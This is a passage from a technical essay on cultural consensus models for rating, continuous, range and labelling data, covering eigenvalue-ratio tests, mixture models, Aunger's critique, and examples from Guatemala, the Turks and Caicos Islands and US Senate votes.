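People often answer on a scale instead, for example by rating how rude an action is from 1 to 7. Anthropologists commonly analyse such ratings with the "informal method". The researcher correlates every pair of respondents across the questions, extracts the first factor from the table of correlations, and uses each person's loading on it as a competence score. The estimated answer to each question is the average rating, weighted by these scores.

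The method has some theoretical support. In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) prove that, under their model, if everyone shares one answer key, the correlation between two respondents' ratings equals the product of each respondent's correlation with that key. The equation for corrected matches has the same form, so the first factor estimates how strongly each person's ratings correlate with the group's answers.

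A loading therefore depends on the questions as well as the person, and a loading of .7 doesn't mean that the person knows 70% of the answers. Suppose that a respondent's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the group's answers to the questions have a standard deviation of 2, the respondent's correlation with the key is .89. If the group's answers have a standard deviation of only .5, the correlation drops to .45. The scores can rank people who answered the same questions, but a researcher shouldn't compare them across questionnaires.

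Correlation also discards each person's overall level. If one respondent rates three actions 1, 2 and 3 for rudeness and another rates them 5, 6 and 7, their ratings correlate perfectly. The second respondent may find all three actions ruder or may just use higher numbers, and the informal method provides no way to tell which. Averaging the raw ratings includes these differences in level, so the estimated answers depend on the mix of high and low raters in the sample. If the researcher standardises each person's ratings first, the result shows which actions the group considers ruder, but not whether it considers any of them rude.

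This may be good enough for a quick ranking of respondents and questions. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a language model is too lenient about a community's manners, because that depends on the level of the ratings.

### Ordered categories

Averaging ratings also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that every rater means the same thing by a 4. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2013) introduced a model for ordered categories that avoids both assumptions. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the evaluation of patients’ mental health scores* (Van den Bergh, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2020) adapts it to forensic psychiatric hospitals, where staff rate patients on criteria such as hostility. Hospitals often average these ratings, although staff at one hospital told the researchers that clinicians rate more leniently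 than psychiatrists.

In the model, each question has a position on a continuous scale, and these positions make up the answer key. A rater's impression of a question, called an appraisal, equals the question's position plus random error. The spread of that error is the question's difficulty divided by the rater's competence, so "competence" here means precision rather than the probability of knowing the answer. Thresholds divide the scale into categories, and the rating is the category the appraisal falls in.

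For a five-point scale, van den Bergh and colleagues start with thresholds at −1.39, −.41, .41 and 1.39. Each rater's thresholds are these numbers multiplied by a scale bias, plus a shift bias. On a question whose key is 0, a rater with no bias and an error spread of 1 uses each rating 20% of the time. With a scale bias of 2 and a shift bias of .5, the thresholds are further apart and higher, so the rater gives a 2 or a 3 about 69% of the time and a 5 4% of the time.

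A rater may favour the middle of the scale because they are competent and the group's answer lies there, or because their thresholds are widely spaced. On the question whose key is 0, doubling a rater's competence has the same effect as doubling the distance between the thresholds. Either change raises the share of 3s from 20% to 38%. But on a question with an extreme key of 2, the more competent rater gives a 5 about 77% of the time, while the rater with widely spaced thresholds does so 32% of the time. The model can therefore separate skill from a reluctance to use the ends of the scale if the questions' keys cover a good part of the range.

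Multiplying everyone's competence and every question's difficulty by the same number would leave the error spreads unchanged, so van den Bergh and colleagues fix both averages at 1. A competence of 1.5 is then 50% higher than the average in that sample. A panel of careless raters also has an average competence of 1, so researchers have to judge the panel's quality from the uncertainty in the estimated key.

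Estimating every threshold freely can also fail when nobody uses one of the ratings. Van den Bergh and colleagues avoid this problem by using only a scale bias and a shift bias for each rater, however many categories there are. They also extend the model to many patients at once, with a separate key for each patient but the same raters throughout, so the researcher can estimate a rater's leniency from all the patients that person has scored.

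### Continuous answers

With a slider or a percentage there are no thresholds to estimate. Anders and colleagues' model for such answers has three equations:

appraisal = key + error

error spread = item difficulty / competence

response = scale bias × appraisal + shift bias

(Their own formula multiplies difficulty by a number that is larger for people who make larger errors, which is equivalent.) The researcher first converts each answer p, between 0 and 1, to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit scale has no ends, so biases can't push an answer past 0% or 100%.

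Anders and colleagues illustrate the biases with a person who judges how radioactive three kinds of fish are after the Fukushima disaster. The person has a scale bias of .75 and a shift bias of 1.5. If the group's answers are .1, .3 and .8, this person's typical answers, leaving out random error, are .46, .70 and .93. The person puts the fish in the right order but considers them all dangerous. The informal method would give this person a high score and miss the exaggeration, while the continuous model estimates both.

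However, the model can only estimate a respondent's bias relative to the other respondents. Anders and colleagues set the average shift bias to zero to make the equations solvable. If everyone in the sample exaggerates the danger of fish, the exaggeration becomes part of the estimated answer key. The model is therefore suitable for studying local beliefs about the danger, but not for assessing the danger itself.

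The model also requires the analyst to decide how to treat answers of 0 and 1, which have no finite logit. In a study of 18 students who estimated the probabilities of 30 events, Anders and colleagues replaced these answers with .001 and .999. On the logit scale, .001 is as far below .01 as .01 is below about .09, so a student who answers 0% out of habit looks much more extreme than one who answers 1%. Repeating such an analysis with a different replacement value would be sensible.

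To decide whether the questions differ in difficulty, Anders and colleagues measure how widely the appraisals spread on each question, after correcting the responses for bias. If all questions were equally hard, these variances would differ only by chance. The researcher calculates how much they vary in the real data, and then makes the same calculation for data simulated from the fitted model. In artificial data with three groups and unequal difficulty, a version without difficulty placed the observed values at the 99th, 97th and 91st percentiles of its simulations, which indicates a poor fit. A version with difficulty placed them at the 52nd, 30th and 22nd. The estimates from that version correlated at .94 or more with the real keys and biases, at .92 with competence and at .84 with difficulty. (The groups had separate keys, which needs a mixture version of the model.)

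Before choosing a model, a researcher has to decide whether the group shares yes-or-no answers or judgments of degree, because the response format doesn't settle which kind of key to estimate. Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025) point out in *The Interval Consensus Model* that people may answer yes or no when asked whether a disease is contagious, although contagiousness is a matter of degree. For such cases, an earlier model by Batchelder and Anders estimates a continuous key from yes-or-no answers.

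### Answers that are ranges

The shared answer may be a range. People might agree that "often" means between 60% and 80% of the time, without favouring any number in between. Kloft and colleagues' interval model is for data in which respondents use two sliders to mark a lower and an upper limit.

The two limits divide the scale into a part below the interval, the interval, and a part above it. The model converts the relative sizes of these parts into a location and a width on unbounded scales. An interval near the end of the original scale, where there is less room, gets a greater converted width than an equally wide one near the middle. For example, the range from 80% to 90% converts to a width of −.85, and the range from 40% to 50% to −1.23. Location and width each follow equations like those of the continuous model, with separate competences and shift biases, but only location has a scale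 bias.

Kloft and colleagues simulated data for 10 to 200 respondents and 5 to 40 questions. The model recovered the shared intervals more accurately than plain means or medians in every condition. They expected at least this, because the data came from the model itself, and they say the extra complexity might not be justified otherwise. Going from 10 to 50 respondents roughly halved the model's error. Even with 10 respondents and 5 questions, the estimated locations correlated at .92 with the true ones. Measuring the respondents takes more questions. With 10 respondents, the correlation between estimated and true competence in judging location was .71 with 20 questions and .80 with 40.

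The better evidence comes from 209 people, mostly psychology students, who gave probability ranges for 16 expressions. Three of these have obvious meanings: "never", "always" and "fifty-fifty chance". Some respondents gave careless or very wide ranges for them, which pulled the median ranges for "never" and "always" towards the middle of the scale. The model gave less weight to inconsistent respondents, and its estimates for these two words stayed close to 0% and 100%. For "potentially" it estimated a wide range, which means people agree that the word is vague. The estimate of where that range lay was also less certain, because the data gave little information about what people agree on.

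The interval model is the wrong choice if respondents use a range to express doubt about a single number. Ten experts who each put the chance of a security breach between 5% and 30% may agree that the risk varies with circumstances, or they may each be unsure of a single figure. The responses look the same in both cases, so researchers have to tell respondents which of the two a range should express.

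### Error tables from crowd labelling

Researchers who pay many people to label data, such as marking comments as insulting or neutral, are more likely to know the Dawid-Skene model. It estimates a table of error rates for each respondent, with one entry for each combination of correct label and given label. The table might show that a respondent labels 30% of insulting comments as neutral but only 2% of neutral comments as insulting. The usual calculation estimates the correct labels from the current error tables, recalculates the tables from those labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

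For two labels, this is nearly the same as the true/false consensus model with guessing bias. Batchelder and Romney describe each respondent by a hit rate, the probability of saying "true" when that is the group's answer, and a false-alarm rate, the probability of saying "true" when it isn't. These two rates determine a two-by-two error table. Competence is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a respondent with a hit rate of .9 and a false-alarm rate of .3 has a competence of .6 and says "true" on three quarters of guesses. The two ignorant respondents from the start of the section each have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of .8, so their competence is zero.

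If someone's false-alarm rate is higher than their hit rate, the Dawid-Skene model can represent this in an error table, and it then counts their answers in reverse. The consensus model can't do this because it doesn't allow a competence below zero. Reversing the answers makes sense for an annotator who has mixed up two buttons, but is much more doubtful for a member of a community who disagrees with its norms.

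The tables grow quickly with more labels. Five categories require 20 error rates for each respondent, while van den Bergh and colleagues' ordinal model needs a competence and two biases. The larger table can capture unusual patterns of error, such as an annotator mistaking sarcasm for praise but making no other errors. Estimating it requires many items of every category. Labelling projects often have thousands of items, but a questionnaire about etiquette may have forty. The categories must also mean the same thing for every item. In a multiple-choice quiz, option B is a different answer each time, so a rate of confusing B with C would be meaningless.

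The original Dawid-Skene model does not account for item difficulty, and it assumes local independence, as the consensus models do. When most annotators share a false belief, it estimates the wrong answer, as the 1986 model did on the Spartacus question.

### Matching the model to the data

Researchers now have free software for most of these models. The R package CCTpack handles true/false, ordered and continuous answers. According to its help page, *Primary function to perform model-based consensus analysis*, it estimates response bias by default, but item difficulty only if the user switches it on. Aßfalg and Erdfelder's CAML, a set of R functions for true/false answers with guessing bias, reports margins of error for each competence. The University of Mannheim offers it free for non-commercial use. Oravecz and colleagues' program BCCT can be used without programming. Kloft and Siepe's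 *intervalpsych*, available on the R package archive CRAN, fits the interval model.

The data sizes below are rough lower limits, mostly from simulations in which the model's assumptions held. Real data sets should be larger, especially for comparing individual respondents.

| Data | Model | Main assumptions besides local independence | Software | Minimum data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True/false or multiple choice | 1986 matching model | Neutral guessing, equal difficulty | ANTHROPAC | About 9 people at a mean competence of .7, more if they know less |
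| True/false with guessing bias | Covariance method | Half the key is "true", equal difficulty | UCINET | Worked with 25 people and 50 questions, guessing neutrally |
| True/false with bias and unequal difficulty | Bayesian model | Hard questions are hard for everyone | BCCT, CCTpack; CAML for bias only | Worked with 25 people and 50 questions |
| Ratings, for a quick ranking | Informal method | Differences in level and scale use don't matter | Any factor-analysis program | No firm figure; short lists give noisy correlations |
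| Ordered ratings | Ordinal model | Raters' thresholds differ only in shift and scale | CCTpack | No firm figure; plan for more than with continuous answers |
| Percentages or sliders | Continuous model | Biases average out across the group | CCTpack | 6 people and 30 questions, or 25 people and 9 questions |
| Ranges | Interval model | The group's answer is itself a range | intervalpsych | 10 people and 5 questions for the key; over 20 questions to measure competence |
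| Fixed labels on many items | Dawid-Skene model | Labels keep their meaning, equal difficulty | Crowd-labelling packages | Many items of every category for each respondent |

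## Checking whether respondents share one answer key

The 1986 procedure produces one answer key and a competence estimate for each respondent from any table of answers, even one that mixes two communities with different customs. The researcher therefore needs a way to tell from the answers whether a single key is plausible.

If respondents share one answer key, a single factor should explain the table of corrected matches, and every respondent should load positively on it. Any further factors should reflect only chance in guessing.

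A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement the factor accounts for. The first eigenvalue is roughly the sum of the respondents' squared competences. For the 41 students in the general-knowledge test, Romney and colleagues report eigenvalues of 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The first is more than five times the second, and the rest decline slowly. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a second eigenvalue of about 2.6 in a table of this size, so these data show no sign of a second answer key.

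### The customary tests

Romney and colleagues ask for a first factor that is all positive and "several times" as large as the next one, but they don't give a number. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, lists the criteria in the form researchers now usually cite: the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, mean competence should be reasonably high, and no respondent's competence should be negative.

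The threshold of three is a convention. Gatewood and Cameron, in *Consensus Analysis and Subcultural Variation*, require a ratio of about 3.5. *Classical Cultural Consensus Analysis* (Hertzog 2026), the manual for an R package, describes the ratio of three as a heuristic, not a significance test. It also distinguishes the eigenvalues of the original agreement table from the sums of squared loadings from a factor analysis. Programs may call either of these "eigenvalues", so when the ratio is close to three, the same data could pass in one program and fail in another.

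The usual minimum for mean competence is about .5. On true-false questions, the average correlation between respondents is roughly the square of their mean competence. Romney and colleagues think the model's assumptions probably don't hold if the average correlation is much below .3, which corresponds to a mean competence of about .55. Hertzog doesn't apply a minimum to the informal method, whose loadings aren't probabilities.

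### Contagion and hot-cold remedies in Guatemala

Weller asked people in the Guatemalan town about two properties of the same 27 diseases. One was whether a disease is contagious, and the other was whether it needs a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a distinction that goes back to the ancient theory of bodily humours. According to Romney and colleagues, many writers had assumed that hot-cold beliefs were part of Latin American culture in the same way as beliefs about contagion. The two sets of answers turned out very differently:

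| | Contagion | Hot-cold | Hot-cold, positive cases only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 24 | 23 | 12 |
| Variance explained by factor 1 | .69 | .23 | .24 |
| Factor 2 | .08 | .20 | .22 |
| Factor 3 | .05 | .10 | .14 |
| Factor 4 | .03 | .10 | .13 |
| Ratio of factor 1 to factor 2 | 8.6 | about 1.2 | about 1.1 |
| Negative loadings on factor 1 | none | 11 | some |

The answers about contagion pass easily, with a mean competence of .82, or .74 in the later Bayesian analysis, which allowed for guessing bias. The answers about remedies fail because the ratio is too low and some loadings are negative. The average correlation between respondents was only .13 for remedies, compared with .69 for contagion.

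Two factors of similar size might mean that the town had two hot-cold systems. To check this, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 people with positive loadings separately. If those people had shared one system, they should have passed the test by themselves, but they again produced two nearly equal factors and some negative loadings. If 12 people answered 27 questions by tossing coins, the first factor would explain about a fifth of the variance, not far below the .24 in these data. Romney and colleagues conclude that the respondents had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicine.

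The raw counts support this conclusion. Respondents agreed unanimously on whether a disease was contagious for nine of the 27 diseases, but they weren't unanimous about the remedy for any. For example, all 24 called smallpox contagious, but the 23 who answered about remedies split 13 to 10 on how to treat it. Still, 20 of the 23 agreed on the remedy for rheumatism, and 20 agreed on the remedy for allergies, so people may share beliefs about a few diseases even when their answers across the whole domain don't fit one answer key.

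Conversely, a domain can pass the eigenvalue-ratio check when some of its questions don't fit the model. In one domain that passed, fourteen people called tonsillitis contagious and ten didn't, but the model gave all 27 of its answers about contagion a probability above .9999. If everyone had a competence of .82, each person would give the group's answer 91% of the time, and a vote as close as 14 to 10 would happen on about 2 in 100,000 questions. The tonsillitis question must have been harder than the others, or some people must have held a different belief about the disease.

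### When two keys pass as one

A sample can also pass when it contains two communities with different keys. Suppose the questions are true-false, half the respondents come from each community, and all have the same competence D. Two members of the same community have an expected corrected match of D². For members of different communities, it is rD², where r is the correlation between the two keys. If half the answers in each key are "true", r is the share of questions on which the keys agree minus the share on which they differ. Anders and colleagues prove a similar rule for continuous answers, in which the correlation between two respondents equals the correlation between their keys multiplied by each respondent's correlation with their own key.

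Each respondent's row in the table of expected corrected matches then has N/2 entries of D² and N/2 entries of rD², if we count the respondent's own entry as D². Adding the two halves gives one eigenvalue, and subtracting them gives the other:

ND²(1 + r)/2 and ND²(1 − r)/2.

Their ratio is therefore

(1 + r)/(1 − r).

Competence and sample size cancel out of the formula, so the ratio equals the number of questions on which the two keys agree divided by the number on which they differ. If the keys differ on a quarter of the questions, r is .5 and the ratio is 3. Two communities could therefore disagree about 10 of 40 rules of etiquette and still meet the customary threshold.

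The other two criteria don't help here. Everyone has the same positive loading, D√((1 + r)/2), which is .61 if the real competence is .7. The respondents split about evenly on the ten disputed questions, so the estimated key depends on small chance differences in the sample. A language model that had learned one community's customs perfectly might be marked wrong on about five of those questions.

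The check for negative loadings is useful when the communities disagree more often than they agree. If their keys differ on three quarters of the questions, r is −.5 and the second factor becomes the first. The ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller is again 3, but one community now has negative loadings on the first factor.

Suppose instead that 80% of respondents belong to one community and 20% to another, and that the two answer keys are unrelated. On true-false questions, the keys would then agree half the time by chance. Each community produces its own factor, with eigenvalues of .8ND² and .2ND², so the ratio is 4. The researcher estimates the majority's competence correctly but gives the minority a competence of zero, even though its members know their own customs just as well. If the real competence is .7, the mean estimate is .56. Both the ratio and the mean are above their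 usual minimums.

In real data, chance would push about half of the minority's loadings slightly below zero, which might alert the researcher. But the researcher could easily dismiss a few small negative loadings as noise, especially when the ratio looks good.

For groups with shares p and 1 − p, the general formula for the ratio is (1 + s)/(1 − s), where s = √(1 − 4p(1 − p)(1 − r²)). It gives these values:

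| Questions on which the keys differ | Groups of 50% and 50% | 80% and 20% | 90% and 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 15.3 | 28.8 |
| 25% | 3 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| 50% (unrelated keys) | 1 | 4 | 9 |

These values leave out luck, which enlarges the second eigenvalue and so usually lowers the ratio. Without luck, a group with a single key would have an infinite ratio. The students' ratio was only about 5 mostly because a 40-question test is noisy. With 400 such questions, it would have been roughly 12, whereas the ratio for a sample with two keys would level off near the value in the table as questions were added. A ratio of 4 is therefore unremarkable for a short questionnaire, but for a long one it is a reason to suspect that respondents don't share one key.

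Gatewood and Cameron's study of attitudes to tourism in the Turks and Caicos Islands is a real example. A random sample of 277 residents rated 119 statements on a five-point scale. The ratio was 4.5, which passes. However, the second eigenvalue was 17.8, and luck would have produced only about 5 in a table of that size. The mean loading was .499 and nine people had negative loadings, so Gatewood and Cameron describe the consensus as marginal. They then analysed each group of islands separately:

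| Residents of | Respondents | Eigenvalue ratio | Mean loading | Negative loadings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Caicos | 22 | 7.2 | .61 | 0 |
| Grand Turk and Salt Cay | 74 | 6.0 | .57 | 0 |
| Providenciales | 141 | 4.9 | .55 | 0 |
| North and Middle Caicos | 40 | 2.3 | .24 | 8 |

The 40 people from North and Middle Caicos had an average loading of only .22 in the combined analysis, and the separate analysis suggests that they don't share any key. A group that shares a different key, like the minority in the 80/20 example, can also have low loadings in a combined analysis, so a researcher has to analyse a low-loading group on its own to distinguish the two cases.

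Of the 14 characteristics that Gatewood and Cameron examined, only place of residence was related to the large second factor. The clearest contrast was between Providenciales and the other two islands, Grand Turk and South Caicos. Each of the three groups passes separately, but the groups seem to answer some questions differently. Gatewood and Cameron stress that a second factor has no fixed meaning and might reflect age in one study and geography in another. Hertzog likewise warns that extra factors don't necessarily represent distinct cultural groups.

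Splitting the sample helps only if the researcher thinks of the right division. If nobody recorded the relevant division, such as which church people attend, the researcher would need a model that estimates several answer keys from the answers themselves.

### Testing predictions instead of a ratio

Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, suggest asking how well the estimated key and competences predict people's answers. They compare the model's predictions with guessing. In general, the proportional reduction in error is

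(errors from guessing − errors from the model)/errors from guessing.

If guessing gets half of the answers wrong and the model gets 15% wrong, the reduction in error is .70. This is easier to interpret than an eigenvalue ratio because it means the model makes 70% fewer errors than guessing. It also measures how much a group shares, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between "one culture" and "no culture".

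The overall rate of agreement with the estimated key can be the same whether respondents share one key or have two. If everyone in the two equal communities whose keys differ on a quarter of the questions has a competence of .7, people match the estimated key 85% of the time on the undisputed questions and about half the time on the disputed ones. Overall, they match it 76% of the time, which is a reduction in error of about .53. A single community with a competence of .53 would produce the same result.

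The researcher can see the difference by calculating the reduction for each question, which would be about .70 for the undisputed questions and zero for the disputed ones. For the 80/20 sample, the researcher should instead calculate it for each respondent, which would give about .70 for the majority and zero for the minority. In small samples, all these figures will be somewhat too high if the researcher estimates the key from the same answers the model then predicts, because each person's answers helped determine the key.

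Anders and colleagues test the number of keys with a posterior predictive check, as they do for item difficulty. They fit a model with one key, simulate 500 tables from it and plot the eigenvalues of those tables with those of the real data. If the real second eigenvalue is well above the simulated second eigenvalues, one key isn't enough.

This check is better than a fixed threshold because the simulated tables contain the amount of chance variation expected for that number of people and questions. Anders and colleagues tried it on the artificial data they had used for item difficulty, in which three groups of 20 respondents answered 30 questions. A model with one key reproduced only the first of the three large eigenvalues, and a model with two keys only the first two. Models with three and four keys both reproduced the whole pattern, but the model with four left one of its groups empty.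 They therefore recommend the smallest number of keys that passes the check.

The check has no numerical cut-off, so the researcher has to judge by eye whether the patterns match. It also depends on the second key visibly affecting the eigenvalues. Anders and colleagues note that this may not happen if the keys are highly correlated or the second group is much smaller than the first. These same cases produce high ratios in the table above.

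Researchers can also simulate other features of the data. For the Guatemalan answers, they could record the closest vote on any disease in each simulated table. If that vote was almost never as close as the real vote on tonsillitis, they would know not to rely on the model's near-certainty about that disease.

None of these checks can show why people agree. People who copied their answers would fit a single key very well, and so might several personas played by one language model. Respondents who don't know the answers and habitually say "true" would also pass the usual tests.

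### Aunger's objection

The anthropologist Robert Aunger objects more fundamentally that the method defines culture as whatever people agree on, so researchers who accept that definition will find culture wherever people agree. Aunger would instead call a belief cultural if people learned it from others, even if few people hold it.

These definitions lead to different conclusions about hot and cold. The classification of foods and remedies as hot or cold almost certainly spread from person to person, since it is very unlikely that many people invented it independently. It is therefore cultural by Aunger's definition, even where people disagree about the details, as they did in Guatemala.

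Agreement can also occur without a cultural system. Aunger cites a study in which Boster and Weller asked Americans to classify foods as hot or cold. Americans have no explicit hot-cold system, but they were as consistent as members of a group that had one. They apparently relied on their knowledge of which foods are spicy and which dishes are served hot or cold. A researcher unfamiliar with the United States could have concluded from the consensus that Americans believe in humours.

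I think these examples show that passing the test isn't evidence of a tradition. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the model estimates the answers a group would give.

 

Some defenders of the method had already made that narrower case. Aunger quotes Borgatti's argument that consensus theory is valuable because it gives clear criteria for when to combine people's answers. On this view, the Guatemalan hot-cold result counts in the method's favour, since the test showed that the researchers should not publish a single key. Other anthropologists, including Garro, Johnson and Griffith, have argued that the analysis is useful even without a consensus, because it helps researchers study variation within a group. Gatewood and Cameron use it this way. They regard diversity as a normal part of culture and say people need to share only enough to cooperate effectively.

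Aunger replies that competence scores are a poor tool for studying variation, because they compare each person with an artificial group standard instead of with other people. That standard may also be unstable. Aunger interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. Different subsets of these data produced significantly different answer keys. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group gave keys that varied almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. Aunger could also fairly easily construct a subset that failed the consensus test, although the other analyses indicated a consensus.

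The constructed subset is weak evidence, because anyone who tries enough subsets will probably find one that fails. Aunger also acknowledges breaking some unwritten rules of the method, for example by recoding the same answers in several ways. The random samples are stronger evidence, because if the model assigns an answer a probability close to 1, another random sample from the same group should rarely reverse it. However, Aunger only summarises these tests and doesn't report how confident the model was about the answers that changed. Researchers can run a similar test by randomly splitting their own sample and comparing the keys from the two halves.

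Aunger also found that researchers applied the criteria inconsistently. Romney and colleagues hesitated to call general knowledge a cultural pattern when mean competence was .54, while other researchers claimed a consensus with lower competence and ratios of around 2.5. Romney and colleagues had a reason to hesitate, since their questions covered many unrelated subjects, but they knew this from the questions themselves rather than from the consensus test.

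Competence scores may also not measure expertise. In the Ituri data, people with high competence weren't more intelligent or better schooled than others, nor were they the ones the community regarded as keepers of traditional knowledge. This conflicts with Garro's finding about curers in Pichátaro. The relationship between agreement and expertise may vary between domains. In the Turks and Caicos, people with a relative working in tourism had slightly lower loadings than people without one (.46 compared with .52). For attitudes like these, a high loading means that someone's opinions are typical, which is little reason to call them an expert.

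Aunger proposes studying how beliefs pass from person to person, and describing a group by the distribution of its members' answers instead of a single key. This would also make it harder to overlook people with little power. Aunger quotes the anthropologist Roger Keesing's warning that shared values can serve some people's interests and harm others'. If older men and young women disagree about whether a wife should ask permission to travel, a key that contains only "yes" omits most of what a developer would need to know.

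## Estimating several answer keys at once

If older men and young women disagree about when a wife should ask permission to travel, a researcher can estimate a separate answer key for each side. Mixture models can do this even when nobody has recorded who is on which side. They assume that the sample contains V groups, each with its own key, and that every respondent answers from exactly one group's key. The researcher then estimates the memberships, keys and competences together from a single table of answers.

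This works for much the same reason that a researcher can estimate competence without a key. A researcher who knew the group memberships could run an ordinary consensus model on each group, and one who knew the keys could assign each respondent to the key that best explains their answers. A common procedure starts from random memberships, estimates the keys, reassigns the respondents, and repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing. It can end at a poor solution, so researchers run it from several starting points.

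Suppose that two communities' rules of etiquette differ on 10 of 40 questions and that everyone has a competence of .7. A mixed sample could pass the usual eigenvalue test, even though the answers contain plenty of information about who belongs to which community. Members give their own community's answer 85% of the time, so each answer to a disputed question multiplies the odds that the respondent belongs to the community it matches by .85/.15, or about 5.7. A researcher who knew both answer keys could classify respondents with only about 6 errors per 1,000. If the communities differed on only two questions, about 15% of respondents would be misclassified.

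### Other ways to divide a sample

Researchers often split the sample by nationality, ethnicity or region before the analysis and estimate a key for each part. This is the better method when they already know which division matters. It needs no special software, and it is clear whom each key describes, as with Gatewood and Cameron's split by island. But if half the people in each of two countries follow one custom and half follow another, splitting by country produces two keys that each mix both customs. For a similar reason, Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, object to using nationality as a proxy for culture. Their analysis identifies the groups, and researchers can check afterwards whether these match nationality, age or anything else.

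A researcher could also sort people by their loadings on the second factor. This works for two communities of equal size whose keys partly agree, because the first factor then reflects what they share, and the second has positive loadings for one community and negative loadings for the other. But if the keys are unrelated and one community is larger, each factor corresponds to one community. The researcher would therefore need to know how the keys are related to interpret the factors, before having estimated the keys. Loadings also don't provide an answer key for either community.

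### Mueller and Veinott's mixture model

Mueller and Veinott adapted a method that market researchers use to divide customers into segments. In one version, each group has its own probability of answering "yes" to each question, equal to the share of its members who do so. They think this suits questions on which people guess or have passing moods, but not questions about settled convictions. For example, it would treat each member of a group of 18 Catholics and 2 Lutherans as 90% likely to say they are Catholic, even though each member is either Catholic or Lutheran. For questions about convictions, they use a "strong consensus" version, in which each group has one answer to every question and members depart from it with the same small probability, usually about .05.

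One way to choose the number of groups is to fit models with one group, two groups and so on, and compare them using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity much as the Deviance Information Criterion does.

Their first example uses votes by US senators in 2005–2006 on 19 issues chosen by the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. In the 1986 analysis, the first factor was 25 times the second, but more than half of the senators had negative loadings, so there was no consensus. The mixture model found four groups without using party membership:

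| Group | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal Democrats | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate Democrats | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate Republicans | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| Conservative Republicans | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The two Republican groups differed on three issues and the two Democratic groups on five. By a rough calculation, the penalty is strict enough to make these divisions credible. A fifth group would need 19 more answers, which with 100 senators would add 19 × ln 100, or about 87 points, to the penalty. Each individual vote that the new group's answers predict correctly and the other four groups' answers don't would offset 2 × ln(.95/.05), or about 6 points, so there would have to be at least 15 such votes. This is an easy example, though, because senators belong to organised parties that opposed each other on 11 of the 19 issues.

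The reanalysis of Weller's Guatemalan data partly contradicts Romney and colleagues. One group was again enough for the answers about contagion. Romney and colleagues had found no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, but the best model in the reanalysis had two groups for those answers. The groups agreed about the treatment of 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14, which included measles, polio and cancer. On those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for diseases considered contagious (a correlation of .79), and the other tended to prescribe cold ones (−.85).

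Two groups that give opposite answers will have opposite correlations with anything, so the opposite signs aren't a separate finding. But the correlations are strong, and Mueller and Veinott hadn't used the answers about contagion to form the groups, so some of the disagreement about remedies was almost certainly systematic. Group membership was also related to age and number of children. The evidence for two complete hot-cold systems is weaker. According to the BIC, two groups describe the answers better than one, but the members of each group could still disagree a good deal among themselves.

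Their last example shows that a majority's key may be the less accurate one. The sociologist David Krackhardt had asked 21 managers at a company who went to whom for advice, covering all 441 possible connections, and averaged their answers. The mixture model instead divided the managers into two groups. About two thirds believed that people mostly sought advice from a few senior figures, while the other third thought that advice-seeking was spread much more evenly. Mueller and Veinott compared both views with a network built only from what managers reported about their own relationships. The minority's view was fairly accurate, and the managers who held it tended to be at the centre of the network. A single key would probably have followed the majority and given some of the best-informed managers low competence scores.

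### Adding competence and response bias

Mueller and Veinott measure a person's competence in a group by how well that group explains the person's answers, but their model gives every member of a group the same reliability. Someone who knows little fits every group badly, and if there are several such people, the researcher may add a group that has no distinct beliefs.

Anders and Batchelder dealt with this in 2012 by adding group membership to the true/false consensus model, as Anders and colleagues recount. Respondents still either know an answer or guess, but the answer they know is the one in their own group's key. The model can therefore treat a poorly informed person as a low-competence member of a group. In 2013, Anders and Batchelder also added group membership to the model for ordered ratings.

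The 2014 model for continuous answers gives each group its own key and its own item difficulties, so a question can be easy in one community and hard in another. Researchers have to choose the number of keys, V, in advance. They usually fit models with roughly as many keys as there are large factors, then compare the models using the posterior predictive check on the eigenvalues.

In the artificial data with three groups, the model put all 60 people in the right group. The continuous model's minimum data requirements, such as 6 people and 30 questions, apply to each group, so a researcher who expects three groups needs at least three times as many people. Anders and colleagues warn that fitting becomes harder with every added group. Group numbers are also arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in another, and software such as CCTpack has to match the labels before combining runs.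 Anders, Alario and Batchelder, in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, describe CCTpack as the only package that handled several keys together with these other extensions when they wrote.

One key was enough for the students' probability estimates, but a second real data set needed more. Anders and colleagues asked 66 people online how important 30 habits are for good health, from 0 to 100%, and compared these models:

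| Keys | Item difficulty | Reproduces the eigenvalues | Reproduces differences between questions | Deviance Information Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not specified | No | Not reported | 9044.3 |
| 2 | Equal | Yes | No | 9001.2 |
| 2 | Unequal | Yes, but the second is too small | Yes | 9447.4 |
| 3 | Equal | Yes | Yes | 8996.0 |

They chose three keys, with groups of 39, 14 and 13 people. The largest group's top priorities were not smoking, exercising, and eating fruit and vegetables. Both smaller groups considered it much more important to avoid genetically modified food and to "detoxify" the body, but one opposed animal products and the other favoured them.

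The table supports rejecting a single key much more strongly than it supports choosing three keys over two. The model with two keys and unequal difficulty passed both checks, though imperfectly, and the model with two keys and equal difficulty scored only about 5 points worse than the model with three. Anders and colleagues had to weigh several imperfect fits, so another analyst could reasonably have reported two groups.

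### Learning the number of groups and predicting new answers

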